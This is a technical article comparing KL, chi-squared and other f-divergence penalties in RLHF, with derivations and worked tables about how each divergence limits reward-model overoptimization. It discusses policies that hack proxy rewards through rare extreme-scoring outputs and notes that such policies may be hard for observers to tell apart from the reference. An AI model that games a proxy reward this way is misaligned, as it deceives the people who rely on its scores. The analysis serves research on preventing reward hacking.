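# Chi-squared and other f-divergence penalties as alternatives to KL regularization

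## Reward maximization with a penalty, and why the penalty's form matters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers start with a model that already writes fluent answers. For any prompt, this model defines a probability distribution over possible outputs, called the reference policy and written π0. Developers sample pairs of outputs from π0, people mark which output in each pair they prefer, and developers train a separate reward model to predict their choices. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher with the reward model.

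The Bradley–Terry model converts people's choices into scores by setting the probability that they prefer output y to output y′ to exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))), where r(y) is the score of y. An output that scores one point above another should win about 73% of their comparisons. The learned score U is only a proxy for the true reward V, which reflects what people want. The error X = U − V comes from scarce data, the biases of the people who compare outputs, and many other sources.

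An optimizer can raise U by raising V or by raising X. To see which happens, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges so that they could measure V for every output. They trained smaller proxy models on its choices and optimized language models against those proxies. True reward rose at first and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. The stage in which true reward falls is overoptimization. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists several symptoms, including repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a badly wrong answer.

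### The objective and the divergences

The usual precaution is to subtract a penalty for moving away from π0. The new policy π maximizes

Eπ[U] − β · D(π ‖ π0),

where Eπ is the average over outputs of π, D measures how far π is from π0, and the strength β sets the price of distance. A small β means strong optimization of the proxy.

Most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence for D, according to Lambert. But in *Lecture 10* of an accompanying course, he notes that many recipes for training reasoning models and agents now omit the penalty, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. Rewards in that kind of training often come from a program that checks the answer, and Lambert considers such rewards much less prone to overoptimization. So the form of the penalty probably matters most where the reward comes from a learned model.

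KL belongs to a large family. Let the density ratio w of an output be its probability under π divided by its probability under π0. An f-divergence is the reference-average E0[f(w)] for some convex function f with f(1) = 0. It is zero when the two policies agree, and each choice of f puts a different price on large and small ratios:

- KL divergence: f(w) = w log w.
- Forward KL: f(w) = −log w.
- Chi-squared divergence: f(w) = ½(w − 1)².

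Papers define the chi-squared divergence differently. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) includes the factor of one half, as here, but writes the penalty in its objective as Eπ[w], which doubles the effective β. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the half.

An example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the difference. A prompt has three possible outputs, two common and one rare. The rare output, C, is a "hack" with the lowest true reward and the highest proxy score. The table takes its reference probabilities and true rewards from this example and adds two new policies, one that moves probability toward the best output, A, and one that moves it toward C.

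| Output | V | π0 | Policy toward A | w | Policy toward C | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 1.73 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 10.00 |

The two policies have almost the same KL divergence from π0, 0.296 for the policy that moves toward A and 0.298 for the one that moves toward C. Yet expected true reward rises from 0.743 under π0 to 0.851 with the move toward A and drops to 0.680 with the move toward C. The chi-squared divergences are 0.264 and 0.827, so a chi-squared penalty is about three times as large for the move toward the hack.

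The gap between the two divergences widens as C becomes rarer under the reference policy. Suppose C had a reference probability of 0.0002, with A and B sharing the rest equally, and the new policy still produced C a fifth of the time. The KL divergence would rise from 0.30 to 1.20, and the chi-squared divergence from 0.83 to nearly 100. This happens because KL is the average of log w over the new policy's outputs, while chi-squared is half the average of w, minus a constant. Each draw of an output that π has made a thousand times more likely contributes 6.9 to the KL divergence and 500 to the chi-squared.

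The chi-squared penalty cannot distinguish a hack from a good answer. Both penalties depend on w alone, so chi-squared would have penalized C just as heavily if C had been an excellent answer. Choosing chi-squared over KL is a different bet about how far to trust high scores on rare outputs. The optimal policies reflect this difference, reweighting π0 exponentially in the proxy score under KL and only linearly, above a threshold, under chi-squared.

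### Light, heavy and Pareto tails

How likely it is to work depends on how extreme the errors can get. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above t falls more slowly than every exponential, meaning that this probability times exp(st) goes to infinity as t grows, for every s > 0. Otherwise it is light-tailed, as normal and exponential distributions are.

Zhang and colleagues describe how heavy a tail is with a parameter θ, where the chance of exceeding t falls roughly like exp(−t^θ). The tail is like that of a normal distribution at θ = 2, exponential at θ = 1, and heavy below 1. Pareto tails are heavier than any on this scale. Their chance of exceeding t falls like t^(−a), where a is the tail index and a smaller a means a heavier tail. The mean is finite only if a is above 1, and the variance only if a is above 2. A score above 100 has a chance of about 4 in 10^44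 under an exponential tail with mean 1, but one in a million under a Pareto tail of index 3 that starts at 1.

### Unlimited proxy reward at vanishing KL

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) motivates the search for other penalties. It proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has expected proxy reward above M and KL divergence below ε. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target.

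The proof uses the fact that an output with score t needs to appear only about 1/t of the time to add one point to the average. If we raise the total probability of all outputs scoring above t to c/t and otherwise leave the policy unchanged, expected proxy reward rises by at least about c. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the density ratio, and that logarithm is at most about −log P(U > t), where P is probability under π0. With an exponential tail, −log P(U > t) grows like t, which cancels the 1/t, so the KL divergence stays at about c however large t is. With a heavy tail, −log P(U > t) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t increases, for every c.

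When the proxy score is heavy-tailed, a policy can raise expected proxy reward substantially with little KL divergence by occasionally producing outputs with extreme scores. Suppose the score under the reference policy π0 has a Pareto tail of index 3 starting at 1, so that its mean is 1.5 and the chance of a score above 10,000 is one in a trillion. A policy that produces such outputs once in a thousand draws, and otherwise imitates π0, raises expected proxy reward by 15 at a KL divergence of 0.02. If it instead produces outputs that score above a million once in 100,000 draws, the gain is again 15, but the KL divergence falls to 0.0003. The chi-squared divergence rises from about 500,000 for the first policy to about 50 million for the second.

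Kwa and colleagues also showed that if the true reward V is light-tailed, expected true reward returns to its reference value as the KL divergence goes to zero. When the heavy tail comes from the error X, there are therefore policies with unlimited proxy gain and no true gain. This result does not require V and X to be independent, but it does require V to be light-tailed. In an earlier forum post, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, the same researchers pointed out that with a heavy-tailed V, expected true reward could even go to minus infinity. They also noted that since such a policy matches the reference almost all the time, someone who watches its outputs may not be able to tell the two apart.

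The theorem shows that such policies exist, and therefore that the KL-penalized objective has no maximum, but it does not show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think proxy reward and KL divergence are more likely to grow together, in which case true reward might grow as well. The problem cannot occur if the reward is bounded. A limit on output length also bounds the reward, because a finite set of outputs has a highest score, but a reward that follows a heavy-tailed curve up to very large values behaves much like an unbounded one in practice. The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed. They are mostly concerned about future rewards tied to open-ended outcomes, such as profits, or scores in a physics simulation whose flaws an agent can exploit for values thousands of times the normal ones.

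The forum post suggests two solutions. One is to bound the reward, but a trading agent with clipped rewards has no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one. The other is to replace KL with a different penalty, such as a cap on how much more likely any action can become.

### Two meanings of overoptimization

Papers on alternatives to KL regularization use "overoptimization" for two different problems, and treating them as one causes much confusion.

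In the tail-driven sense, the problem is that errors can be enormous. The model is U = V + X, and the outcome depends on how the tail of X compares with the tail of V. The same analysis applies beyond language models. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied a measure equal to a goal plus an independent discrepancy and asked how well the two correlate among the top-scoring options. With normal distributions, the correlation falls toward zero very slowly. With a power-law discrepancy whose tail is thicker than the goal's, it becomes negative, so further selection does harm. Zhang and colleagues restate the KL failure for heavy-tailed rewards and replace KL with Rényi divergences, a related family whose order-2 member is the logarithm of one plus the unhalved chi-squared.

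In the coverage-driven sense, errors don't have to be large. Huang and colleagues assume true rewards between 0 and a fixed maximum, which rules out heavy tails. The problem comes from the data. People compare outputs drawn from π0, so the reward model is trained on few examples of outputs that π0 rarely produces, and its scores for them may be moderately too high or too low. An optimizer drifts toward the outputs whose scores are too high.

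The chi-squared divergence limits the average error under the new policy. That average equals E0[wX], and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its size is at most the square root of E0[w²] times the root-mean-square error under π0. E0[w²] is called the coverage coefficient. It equals Eπ[w], the average density ratio under the new policy, and also equals one plus twice the chi-squared divergence. In the table's example, the policy toward C has a coverage coefficient of 2.65, so if the reward model's root-mean-square error is 0.1 on reference outputs, its average error on that policy's outputs is at most about 0.16. If C's reference probability is 0.0002 instead, the coefficient is about 200 and the limit is 1.4, which is too loose to be useful for rewards between 0 and 1. A small KL divergence gives no such guarantee, because the coverage coefficient can still be huge, as the Pareto example showed.

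Most of the theory about which penalty works under which error distribution concerns tail-driven overoptimization. Most papers that propose algorithms start from coverage. Huang and colleagues do, as does *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which retrains the reward model to stop it overrating unfamiliar outputs and then finds the KL penalty unnecessary. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) addresses the data itself by choosing which outputs receive true labels before optimization begins.

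The overoptimization that researchers have measured looks more like the coverage kind. Gao and colleagues distinguished independent noise in the proxy from the proxy's failure on outputs unlike its training data, and expected the latter to be the main cause of the fall in true reward. Kwa and colleagues' theorems imply that light-tailed error independent of V should not produce overoptimization under a KL penalty, so they had to explain why it had been observed. Their best guess was that error and true reward are not independent, and that whatever earns an undeserved high score also tends to make the output worse. They did not rule out that the reward models in the earlier experiments had heavy-tailed errors.

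Limited data can also cap the true gain without any heavy tail, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) showed in a model with normally distributed true rewards. In that model, the achievable gain grows like the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once the number of comparisons is the limit, a larger KL budget no longer increases the gain, but more comparisons do. More comparisons would do little for a trading agent whose profits are heavy-tailed. Bounding the reward would fix the tail problem but would not reduce the coverage problem that comes from limited data.

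## How each divergence turns proxy scores into weights

For a given prompt, choosing a policy amounts to choosing a density ratio w for every output. In terms of w, the penalized objective is

E0[wU] − β · E0[f(w)].

The ratios must average to 1 under π0, so that the new probabilities sum to one, and none can be negative.

### The general solution

Lagrange multipliers reduce this to a separate equation for each output. Let c be the multiplier for the constraint that the ratios average to 1, and α(y) ≥ 0 the multiplier for the constraint that w(y) is not negative. At the optimum,

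U(y) − β f′(w(y)) − c + α(y) = 0.

A standard optimality condition, complementary slackness, allows α(y) to be positive only if w(y) is zero. So every output that keeps some probability satisfies U = c + β f′(w). Its score equals a constant, the same for all outputs to the prompt, plus the marginal penalty for making it more likely. If f is strictly convex, f′ has an inverse, and

w = (f′)⁻¹((U − c)/β).

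If (U − c)/β is below f′(0), the lowest value f′ can take, no positive w solves the equation and the output gets w = 0. The constant c is whatever makes the weights average to 1.

*Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) derived this solution for language models. *A Regularized Approach to Sparse Optimal Policy in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yang and Zhang, 2019) had already derived a similar one for agents that receive a bonus for acting randomly instead of a penalty for leaving a reference policy. That solution also applies an inverse derivative to a shifted score and replaces negative results with zero.

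Convex duality leads to the same answer. The convex conjugate of f is f*(s), the maximum of sw − f(w) over w ≥ 0, and its derivative is the maximizing w. The best achievable value of the objective equals the minimum over c of

c + β · E0[f*((U − c)/β)],

which is a problem in one variable however many outputs there are. Under KL the minimum is β log E0[exp(U/β)], a smoothed version of the highest score. Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Softmax and Entropy*, credit Geist and colleagues (2019) with the version for sequential decisions. Roulet, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Functions and Operators Generated by f-Divergences*, used f-divergences to build loss functions for classifiers, with KL giving the usual cross-entropy loss.

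When one can list the outputs, c is easy to find by bisection, because the average weight falls as c rises. A formula for c is often unavailable, as *Enforcing KL Regularization in General Tsallis Entropy Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Learning* (2022) notes for most orders of the power family described below.

### Why the constant cannot be divided out

Under KL, f′(w) = log w + 1, so w = exp((U − c)/β − 1). Subtracting c multiplies every weight by the same factor, exp(−c/β), so one can compute exp(U/β) for each output and normalize afterwards.

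If the weight function is not exponential, c changes the ratios between weights. Under chi-squared, for example, outputs that score 3 and 2 have weights (3 − λ)/β and (2 − λ)/β. The first is 1.5 times the second if the threshold λ is 0, and 3 times if λ is 1.5.

The normalization is easy to get wrong. Wang and colleagues first divide (f′)⁻¹(U/β) by a normalizing constant, which is correct only for KL, and then switch to the version with c inside the function. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) states that the optimal weights are proportional to a power of 1 + (p − 1)U/β, where p is the order of the divergence, but the last line of its proof needs a shift inside the function.

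Adding 100 to every proxy score raises every policy's expected proxy reward by 100, so the optimal policy cannot change. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) relies on this property in its analysis. The correct chi-squared solution has the property because λ also rises by 100. Weights proportional to 1 + U/β are incorrect because the shift makes them almost equal, which returns the policy nearly to the reference.

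If all scores are nonnegative, the proportional formula for chi-squared gives the optimal policy for a penalty of strength β + E0[U], not β. This effective strength varies from prompt to prompt, depends on the zero point of the reward scale, and never falls below E0[U], however small β is. Comparing penalties at the same β therefore requires knowing which formula the code uses.

### The weight functions

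Most of the common penalties belong to one family, the power divergences of order p:

f(w) = (w^p − pw + p − 1) / (p(p − 1)).

Order 2 is chi-squared with the factor of one half. As p approaches 1 the divergence becomes KL, and as p approaches 0 it becomes forward KL. The α-divergences in Wang and colleagues' paper, with α between 0 and 1, are the orders p = 1 − α. For p above 1, the solution is

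w = ((p − 1)(U − λ)/β)^(1/(p − 1))

above the threshold λ = c − β/(p − 1), and zero below it. In the table, s stands for (U − c)/β. Terms in f proportional to w − 1 don't affect the divergence, because w − 1 averages to zero, so the table leaves them out where that is simpler.

| Divergence | f(w) | f′(w) | Weight w | Can w be zero? | Growth of w with U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −log w | −1/w | β/(c − U) | No | Reciprocal, without limit as U nears c |
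| KL | w log w | log w + 1 | Proportional to exp(U/β) | No | Exponential |
| Chi-squared (p = 2) | ½(w − 1)² | w − 1 | (U − λ)/β above λ | Yes | Linear |
| Order 3 | (w³ − 3w + 2)/6 | (w² − 1)/2 | √(2(U − λ)/β) above λ | Yes | Square root |
| Order p > 1 | (w^p − pw + p − 1)/(p(p − 1)) | (w^(p−1) − 1)/(p − 1) | ((p − 1)(U − λ)/β)^(1/(p−1)) above λ | Yes | Power 1/(p − 1) |
| Jensen–Shannon | w log w − (w + 1) log((w + 1)/2) | log(2w/(w + 1)) | exp(s)/(2 − exp(s)) | No | Without limit as s nears log 2 |
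| Total variation | ½\|w − 1\| | −½ below 1, ½ above | 0 or 1, except at the top score | Yes | In steps |

How fast an output's weight w grows with its score U depends on the second derivative of f. With c held fixed, the rate is 1/(β f″(w)), which is w^(2 − p)/β for the power family. Under KL, the rate is proportional to w, so an output that is a thousand times as likely as before gains weight a thousand times as fast as one whose probability hasn't changed. Under chi-squared, each extra point of score adds 1/β to the weight of any output above the threshold. At order 3, the rate falls as w grows.

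As p increases further, the power 1/(p − 1) approaches zero and the weights above the threshold become nearly equal. If β shrinks fast enough for the policy to still move away from the reference policy, the limit is a hard cap on w, with every output above the threshold at the cap.

Forward KL is more permissive than KL toward high scores. Its constant c must lie above the highest score, and an output's weight explodes as its score approaches c. If scores have no upper limit, no finite c works. Jensen–Shannon behaves like KL for low scores and more like forward KL for high ones. (The formula in Labbi and colleagues' table has an extra factor of 2 in the exponent, which corresponds to half of the f they list.)

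For total variation, f′ takes only two values and so has no usable inverse, but one can solve the problem directly. Moving probability δ from one output to another that is already at or above its reference probability adds βδ to the penalty, however rare the second output was. The optimal policy therefore moves all probability from outputs that score more than β below the best one to the best one, and leaves the rest at their reference probabilities. If the top-scoring output is a rare hack, it receives all the moved probability, so total variation is a poor choice against reward hacking.

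### Five outputs at the same strength

Suppose that a prompt has five possible outputs, and that the rarest has a very high proxy score. With β = 1, the optimal probabilities are:

| Output | U | π0 | KL | Chi-squared | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.300 | 0.011 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.400 | 0.040 | 0.339 | 0.420 |
| C | 2 | 0.200 | 0.055 | 0.369 | 0.352 |
| D | 3 | 0.099 | 0.074 | 0.282 | 0.224 |
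| E | 10 | 0.001 | 0.819 | 0.010 | 0.004 |

If every output kept some probability, the chi-squared threshold λ would be E0[U] − β = 0.107. Output A scores below that, so its weight must be zero. The other four outputs have a total reference probability of 0.7, so the weights average to 1 under the reference when 1.107 − 0.7λ = 1, which gives λ = 0.153. Output E's weight is then 10 − 0.153, or about 9.8. At order 3, bisection gives λ = 0.449 and a weight of 4.4 for E.

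KL makes E 819 times as likely as it was. Even D, which has the second-highest score, loses probability, because nearly all the probability goes to E. If E scored 20 instead of 10, its probability would exceed 99.99% under KL but would be 2.0% under chi-squared and 0.6% at order 3.

At equal β, however, KL allows more optimization of the proxy than chi-squared does. The expected proxy score is 1.11 under π0, 2.02 under chi-squared and 8.57 under KL. Raising β to about 2.13 for KL lowers its expected score to 2.02 as well. Output E then has a probability of 5.6%, still more than five times its probability under chi-squared, and A keeps about 15%. For the same proxy gain, chi-squared adds less probability to the output with the extreme score and takes more away from the worst output.

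### The barrier condition

Whether the optimal policy can give an output zero probability depends on f′(0). Raising an output's w slightly from zero changes the objective at a rate proportional to U − c − β f′(0). If f′(w) goes to minus infinity as w approaches zero, this rate is infinite for any finite score, so the optimal policy keeps every w positive. KL, forward KL and Jensen–Shannon all have this property.

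Chi-squared does not keep every weight positive, because f′(0) is finite, at −1. As an output's weight rises from zero, the objective changes at the rate U − c + β, or U − λ. This rate is negative for every output below the threshold λ, so those outputs get zero weight. The same is true of every order p above 1, since f′(0) = −1/(p − 1) is also finite.

Li and colleagues proved in 2019 that an infinite derivative at zero rules out zero probabilities. Wang and colleagues later required the same of f, stating the condition as 0 being outside the domain of f′. A finite f′(0) makes zeros possible but does not guarantee them. The chi-squared policy keeps every output if β is at least the gap between the average and lowest scores, which is 1.107 in the example.

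Some reinforcement learning researchers wanted policies that give bad actions zero probability. The usual bonus for random behavior, Shannon entropy, leads to exponential weights, which leave some probability on terrible actions. *Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization* (2017) instead used a bonus based on ½(1 − Σπ²), a special case of Tsallis entropy. With n actions, τ times this bonus has the same effect as a chi-squared penalty toward the uniform policy with β = τ/n. *q-Munchausen Reinforcement Learning* (2022) writes the resulting policy as linear in an action's estimated long-run reward above a threshold and zero below it. For Tsallis entropies of other orders, according to *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the weights follow a "q-exponential", which is the power function derived above.

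Methods that give some actions zero weight have had mixed results. In *Path Consistency Learning in Tsallis Entropy Regularized MDPs*, Nachum, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2018) found that Tsallis entropy had an advantage over Shannon entropy, especially in problems with many actions. But *Enforcing KL Regularization* reports that value-based methods typically do worse with Tsallis entropy than with Shannon entropy, often because they explore too little. Labbi and colleagues avoid orders above 1 because the zeros make the policy a non-smooth function of its parameters, which complicates gradient-based training. For orders between 0 and 1, they proved that the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with problem size, whereas their bound for the usual exponential policy grows exponentially.

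The zeros cause a more specific problem in preference training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on people's comparisons, without a reward model. It relies on the equation U = c + β f′(w), which gives an output's score U in terms of its density ratio w. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two outputs' scores, so c cancels and we don't have to estimate it by sampling many outputs. But the equation holds only where w is positive. In the example, the chi-squared policy would be the same if A scored −50 instead of 0, so we can't recover A's score from the policy.

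Pure chi-squared therefore fails the condition that Wang and colleagues need for their generalization of DPO, and Wu and colleagues also exclude it from their theory. Li and colleagues proved that adding any positive amount of a penalty that has the barrier solves the problem. Huang and colleagues combine chi-squared with KL for this reason, which gives f′(w) = w + log w.

### Small departures from the reference policy

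When the policy barely moves, the choice among smooth divergences hardly matters. Near w = 1,

f(w) ≈ f′(1)(w − 1) + ½ f″(1)(w − 1)².

The first term averages to zero, so the divergence is approximately f″(1) times the chi-squared divergence. The optimal weights are then approximately

w ≈ 1 + (U − E0[U]) / (β f″(1)),

and the proxy gain is approximately the variance of U under π0 divided by β f″(1). For chi-squared, both formulas are exact as long as no output falls to zero.

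All power divergences in the form above have f″(1) = 1, so they agree at the same β. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) imposes this value on every f to put different divergences on one scale. Without it, comparisons at equal β can mislead. Jensen–Shannon as defined in the table has f″(1) = ½, so it behaves like KL with half the β. Chi-squared without the factor of ½, the version that Wang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both list, behaves like KL with twice the β. Total variation can't be matched to KL this way because it has a kink at w = 1 and no second derivative there. If β exceeds the range of the scores, total variation leaves the policy exactly at π0.

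With β = 20 in the five-output example, the proxy gain is between 0.047 and 0.050 under KL, chi-squared and order 3. Output D's weight is 1.10 under KL and 1.09 under the other two. E's weights differ noticeably, at 1.56, 1.44 and 1.38, because its score is almost nine points above the average and the approximation requires that distance to be small compared with β. For outputs with ordinary scores, a large enough β makes all three penalties give nearly the same weights, but if scores have no upper limit, some outputs will always have different weights under different penalties.

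## Which error tails each penalty can withstand

If the proxy reward has no upper limit, the penalized objective may have no maximum. Kwa and colleagues proved that this happens under KL whenever the proxy reward is heavy-tailed. For other divergences, whether a maximum exists depends on how fast the convex conjugate f* grows.

### The dual criterion

Recall that the best achievable value of the objective is the minimum over c of

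c + β · E0[f*((U − c)/β)].

The optimum is therefore finite exactly when f*((U − c)/β) has a finite expectation under π0 for some shift c.

This result comes from the study of financial risk. Ben-Tal and Teboulle (2007), in *An Old-New Concept of Convex Risk Measures*, used duality to link f-divergences to the optimized certainty equivalent, a criterion for valuing uncertain outcomes that they had introduced in 1986. The minimum above is that criterion with its signs reversed. Distributionally robust optimization, surveyed in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), relies on the same duality. In that field, an analyst starts with a reference model of losses and looks for the worst expected loss under any model within a given divergence of it. If "loss" is replaced by "proxy reward", the worst-case model is the optimal policy. *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking* (2023) solves the same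 problem for people who choose optimistic beliefs under a penalty that grows with the divergence from a reference belief.

The criterion applies to U, not the error X. But if the true reward V is bounded, U meets each condition below exactly when X does, even if X and V are dependent.

### Conditions for individual penalties

The table gives the conjugate for nonnegative s, the range that matters for high scores. These conjugates level off for very low scores, so low-scoring outputs cannot make the optimum infinite. All rows assume that U has a finite mean under π0.

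| Penalty | f*(s) for s ≥ 0 | Condition for a finite optimum | Pareto tails allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | exp(s − 1) | E0[exp(U/β)] is finite | None |
| Order p > 1 | ((1 + (p − 1)s)^(p/(p−1)) − 1)/p | Finite moment of order p/(p − 1) | a > p/(p − 1) |
| Chi-squared (p = 2) | s + s²/2 | Finite variance | a > 2 |
| Hard cap, w ≤ K | Ks | Finite mean | a > 1 |

The last column follows because a Pareto tail of index a has a finite moment of order q only if a > q. Since q falls as p rises, penalties of higher order p tolerate heavier tails. Order 1.5 requires a > 3, chi-squared requires a > 2, and order 4 requires a > 4/3.

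For the power divergences, β doesn't affect whether the optimum is finite, because multiplying U by a constant or shifting it can't turn a finite moment into an infinite one. Under KL, β matters if the tail is exponential. Suppose U is exponential with mean 1 under the reference policy. A policy under which U is exponential with mean m has a KL divergence of m − 1 − log m, so the objective is m − β(m − 1 − log m). If β is above 1, the best m is β/(β − 1), which is 2 at β = 2 and 11 at β = 1.1. At β = 1, the objective is 1 + log m, which has no maximum.

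A finite optimum also bounds the tail. *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization* (2026) uses this kind of reasoning to derive tail bounds from a dual penalty. If the KL optimum is finite, the probability of a score above t falls at least as fast as exp(−t/β), up to a constant. If the chi-squared optimum is finite, that probability falls at least as fast as 1/t².

With a hard cap, the best policy gives every output above some threshold the maximum weight K and drops the rest. Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015) point out in *What's in a ball?* that this policy's expected score is the conditional value at risk, a standard risk measure equal to the average of the top 1/K of the reference score distribution. If the scores have a Pareto tail of index 1.5 starting at 1, the reference mean is 3, and a cap of 100 limits expected proxy reward to the average of the top 1%, about 65, even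 though the scores have infinite variance.

Some penalties without a hard cap also tolerate every Pareto tail with a finite mean. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (Deo, 2025) uses f(w) = exp(w − 1) − w. Its conjugate is (1 + s) log(1 + s) for s ≥ 0, so the optimum is finite whenever U log U has a finite mean for large U. The weights grow only logarithmically with the score. This leaves very little freedom to favor any output strongly, whether a hack or an excellent answer, since f is already about 180 million at w = 20.

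### Building the policies that break a penalty

When the moment condition fails, one can construct the offending policies directly. Suppose U has a Pareto tail of index a starting at 1, so it exceeds t with probability t^(−a). As in the KL proof, the policy raises the total probability of scores above t to c/t and scales down everything else. The average score above t is at/(a − 1), so the proxy gain approaches ca/(a − 1) as t grows.

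Each output above t now has a density ratio of c · t^(a−1). The chi-squared divergence is about half the square of this ratio times the reference probability t^(−a), which is

½ c² t^(a−2).

The other outputs each lose a fraction c/t of their probability, which adds about ½(c/t)² to the divergence. If a is below 2, the divergence goes to zero as t grows while the proxy gain stays constant. Since c can be any number, a policy can gain arbitrarily large proxy reward with arbitrarily small chi-squared divergence, just as it can under KL with any heavy tail.

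With a = 1.5 and c = 10, a policy that scores above a million once in 100,000 draws gains about 30 points at a chi-squared divergence of 0.05. A policy that scores above 100 million once in ten million draws gains the same amount at a divergence of 0.005. With a = 3, the second policy would have a divergence of 5 billion.

For order p, the same construction gives a divergence of about

c^p t^(a(p−1)−p) / (p(p − 1)),

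which vanishes if a is below p/(p − 1).

Chi-squared also fails at a = 2, where the variance is infinite, but the construction does not show this. Its divergence approaches ½c² and its gain approaches 2c, so the objective from these policies never exceeds 2/β. The dual criterion implies that better policies exist, and they spread the added probability over many scales. If we add εU to the density ratio of every output that scores between t and T, and take the probability from the rest, the gain is about 2ε log(T/t) and the divergence about ε² log(T/t). For a gain of M we need ε = M/(2 log(T/t)), and the divergence is then M²/(4 log(T/t)), which goes to zero as T grows. It falls so slowly that a gain of 10 at a divergence of 0.1 requires scores that span 108 orders of magnitude, which makes the failure at exactly a = 2 unimportant in practice. For order p at a = p/(p − 1), adding a multiple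 of U^(1/(p−1)) works the same way.

Deo proves the general result for tails that follow a power law only approximately. Any limit on the order-p divergence, however tight, admits distributions with an infinite mean if the tail index a is between 1 and p/(p − 1). The proof shows that the tail can become heavier, with its index falling from a to any value above a(p − 1)/p. Chi-squared (p = 2) therefore allows the index to fall by up to half, and the mean stays finite if a/2 is above 1, which is again the condition a > 2.

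The optimal chi-squared policy's weights grow linearly with the score, which lowers the tail index from a to a − 1. When 2 < a ≤ 3, the proxy reward under this policy therefore has a finite mean but an infinite variance. The optimum exists, but reward averages over sampled outputs would converge slowly, which could make training unstable.

### When scores have a maximum

Because output length is limited, a real language model always has a finite optimum. The moment conditions still determine how much that optimum depends on the highest possible score. Suppose that scores follow a Pareto distribution starting at 1, except that a ceiling T replaces any score above it. With β = 10, the chi-squared policy keeps every output, and its proxy gain is exactly the variance of the scores divided by 10:

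| Tail index a | Proxy gain, T = 1 million | Proxy gain, T = 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| 1.5 | 399 | 3,999 |

The ceiling does not affect the gain at index 3, but at index 1.5 raising it a hundredfold multiplies the gain by ten. Under KL with the same β, nearly all the probability goes to outputs at the ceiling, and the gain for all three indices is about a million or 100 million, depending on the ceiling.

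### Lognormal errors

Lognormal variables, whose logarithms are normally distributed, have finite moments of every order but no finite exponential moment. The KL penalty therefore fails for lognormal errors, but penalties of any order p above 1 work.

Risk analysts find the power divergences too strict for lognormal models. Kruse and colleagues showed that limiting such a divergence from a lognormal model allows slightly heavier lognormal tails but no power-law tails, which they want to include because real losses might follow a power law. They constructed divergences that grow faster than KL but more slowly than the power family, and these still keep the worst case finite. For one lognormal model, their divergence grows like w · exp(θ√(log w)), with θ above 1. At w = 1,000 and θ = 1.5, this is about 50 per unit of probability under the new policy, compared with 6.9 for KL and 500 for chi-squared.

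In reward maximization, excluding power laws is an advantage if the extreme scores are errors. An intermediate divergence would suit a designer who is confident that the errors have tails no heavier than lognormal and wants to keep more of the gain from rare outputs. However, the divergence has to match the reference distribution, and Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2019) show in *The joint impact of F-divergences and reference models* that no single f-divergence is appropriate for every reference distribution.

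### Divergences weaker than KL

Several alternatives to KL give less protection than KL does. The relevant quantity is the limit of f(w)/w as w grows, which is the maximum penalty per unit of probability moved to extremely rare outputs. *Welfare at Risk* (2025) notes that f*(s) is finite only for s up to about this limit. If the limit is a finite number b, then f* is infinite for every score above c + βb. An unbounded proxy reward exceeds that level with positive probability for any c, so the optimum is infinite even if the errors are Gaussian.

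For KL, f(w)/w equals log w, and for chi-squared it is about w/2, so both grow without limit. For forward KL the limit is 0, for total variation ½, and for Jensen–Shannon log 2. The squared Hellinger distance, which *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) lists with f(w) = (√w − 1)², has a limit of 1. (That source uses the name "reverse KL" for −log w, the divergence called forward KL here.)

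The outputs that lose probability also add to the divergence, but their contribution depends only on how much they lose. Moving half of all probability to arbitrarily rare outputs therefore gives a divergence of at most 0.69 under forward KL, 0.59 under squared Hellinger, 0.50 under total variation and 0.43 under Jensen–Shannon, before multiplying by β. If proxy scores are standard normal, moving half the probability to scores above 10 raises the average score by about 5, and moving it to scores above 100 raises the average by about 50. These four divergences are nearly the same in both cases, while the standard KL divergence rises from 26 to about 2,500.

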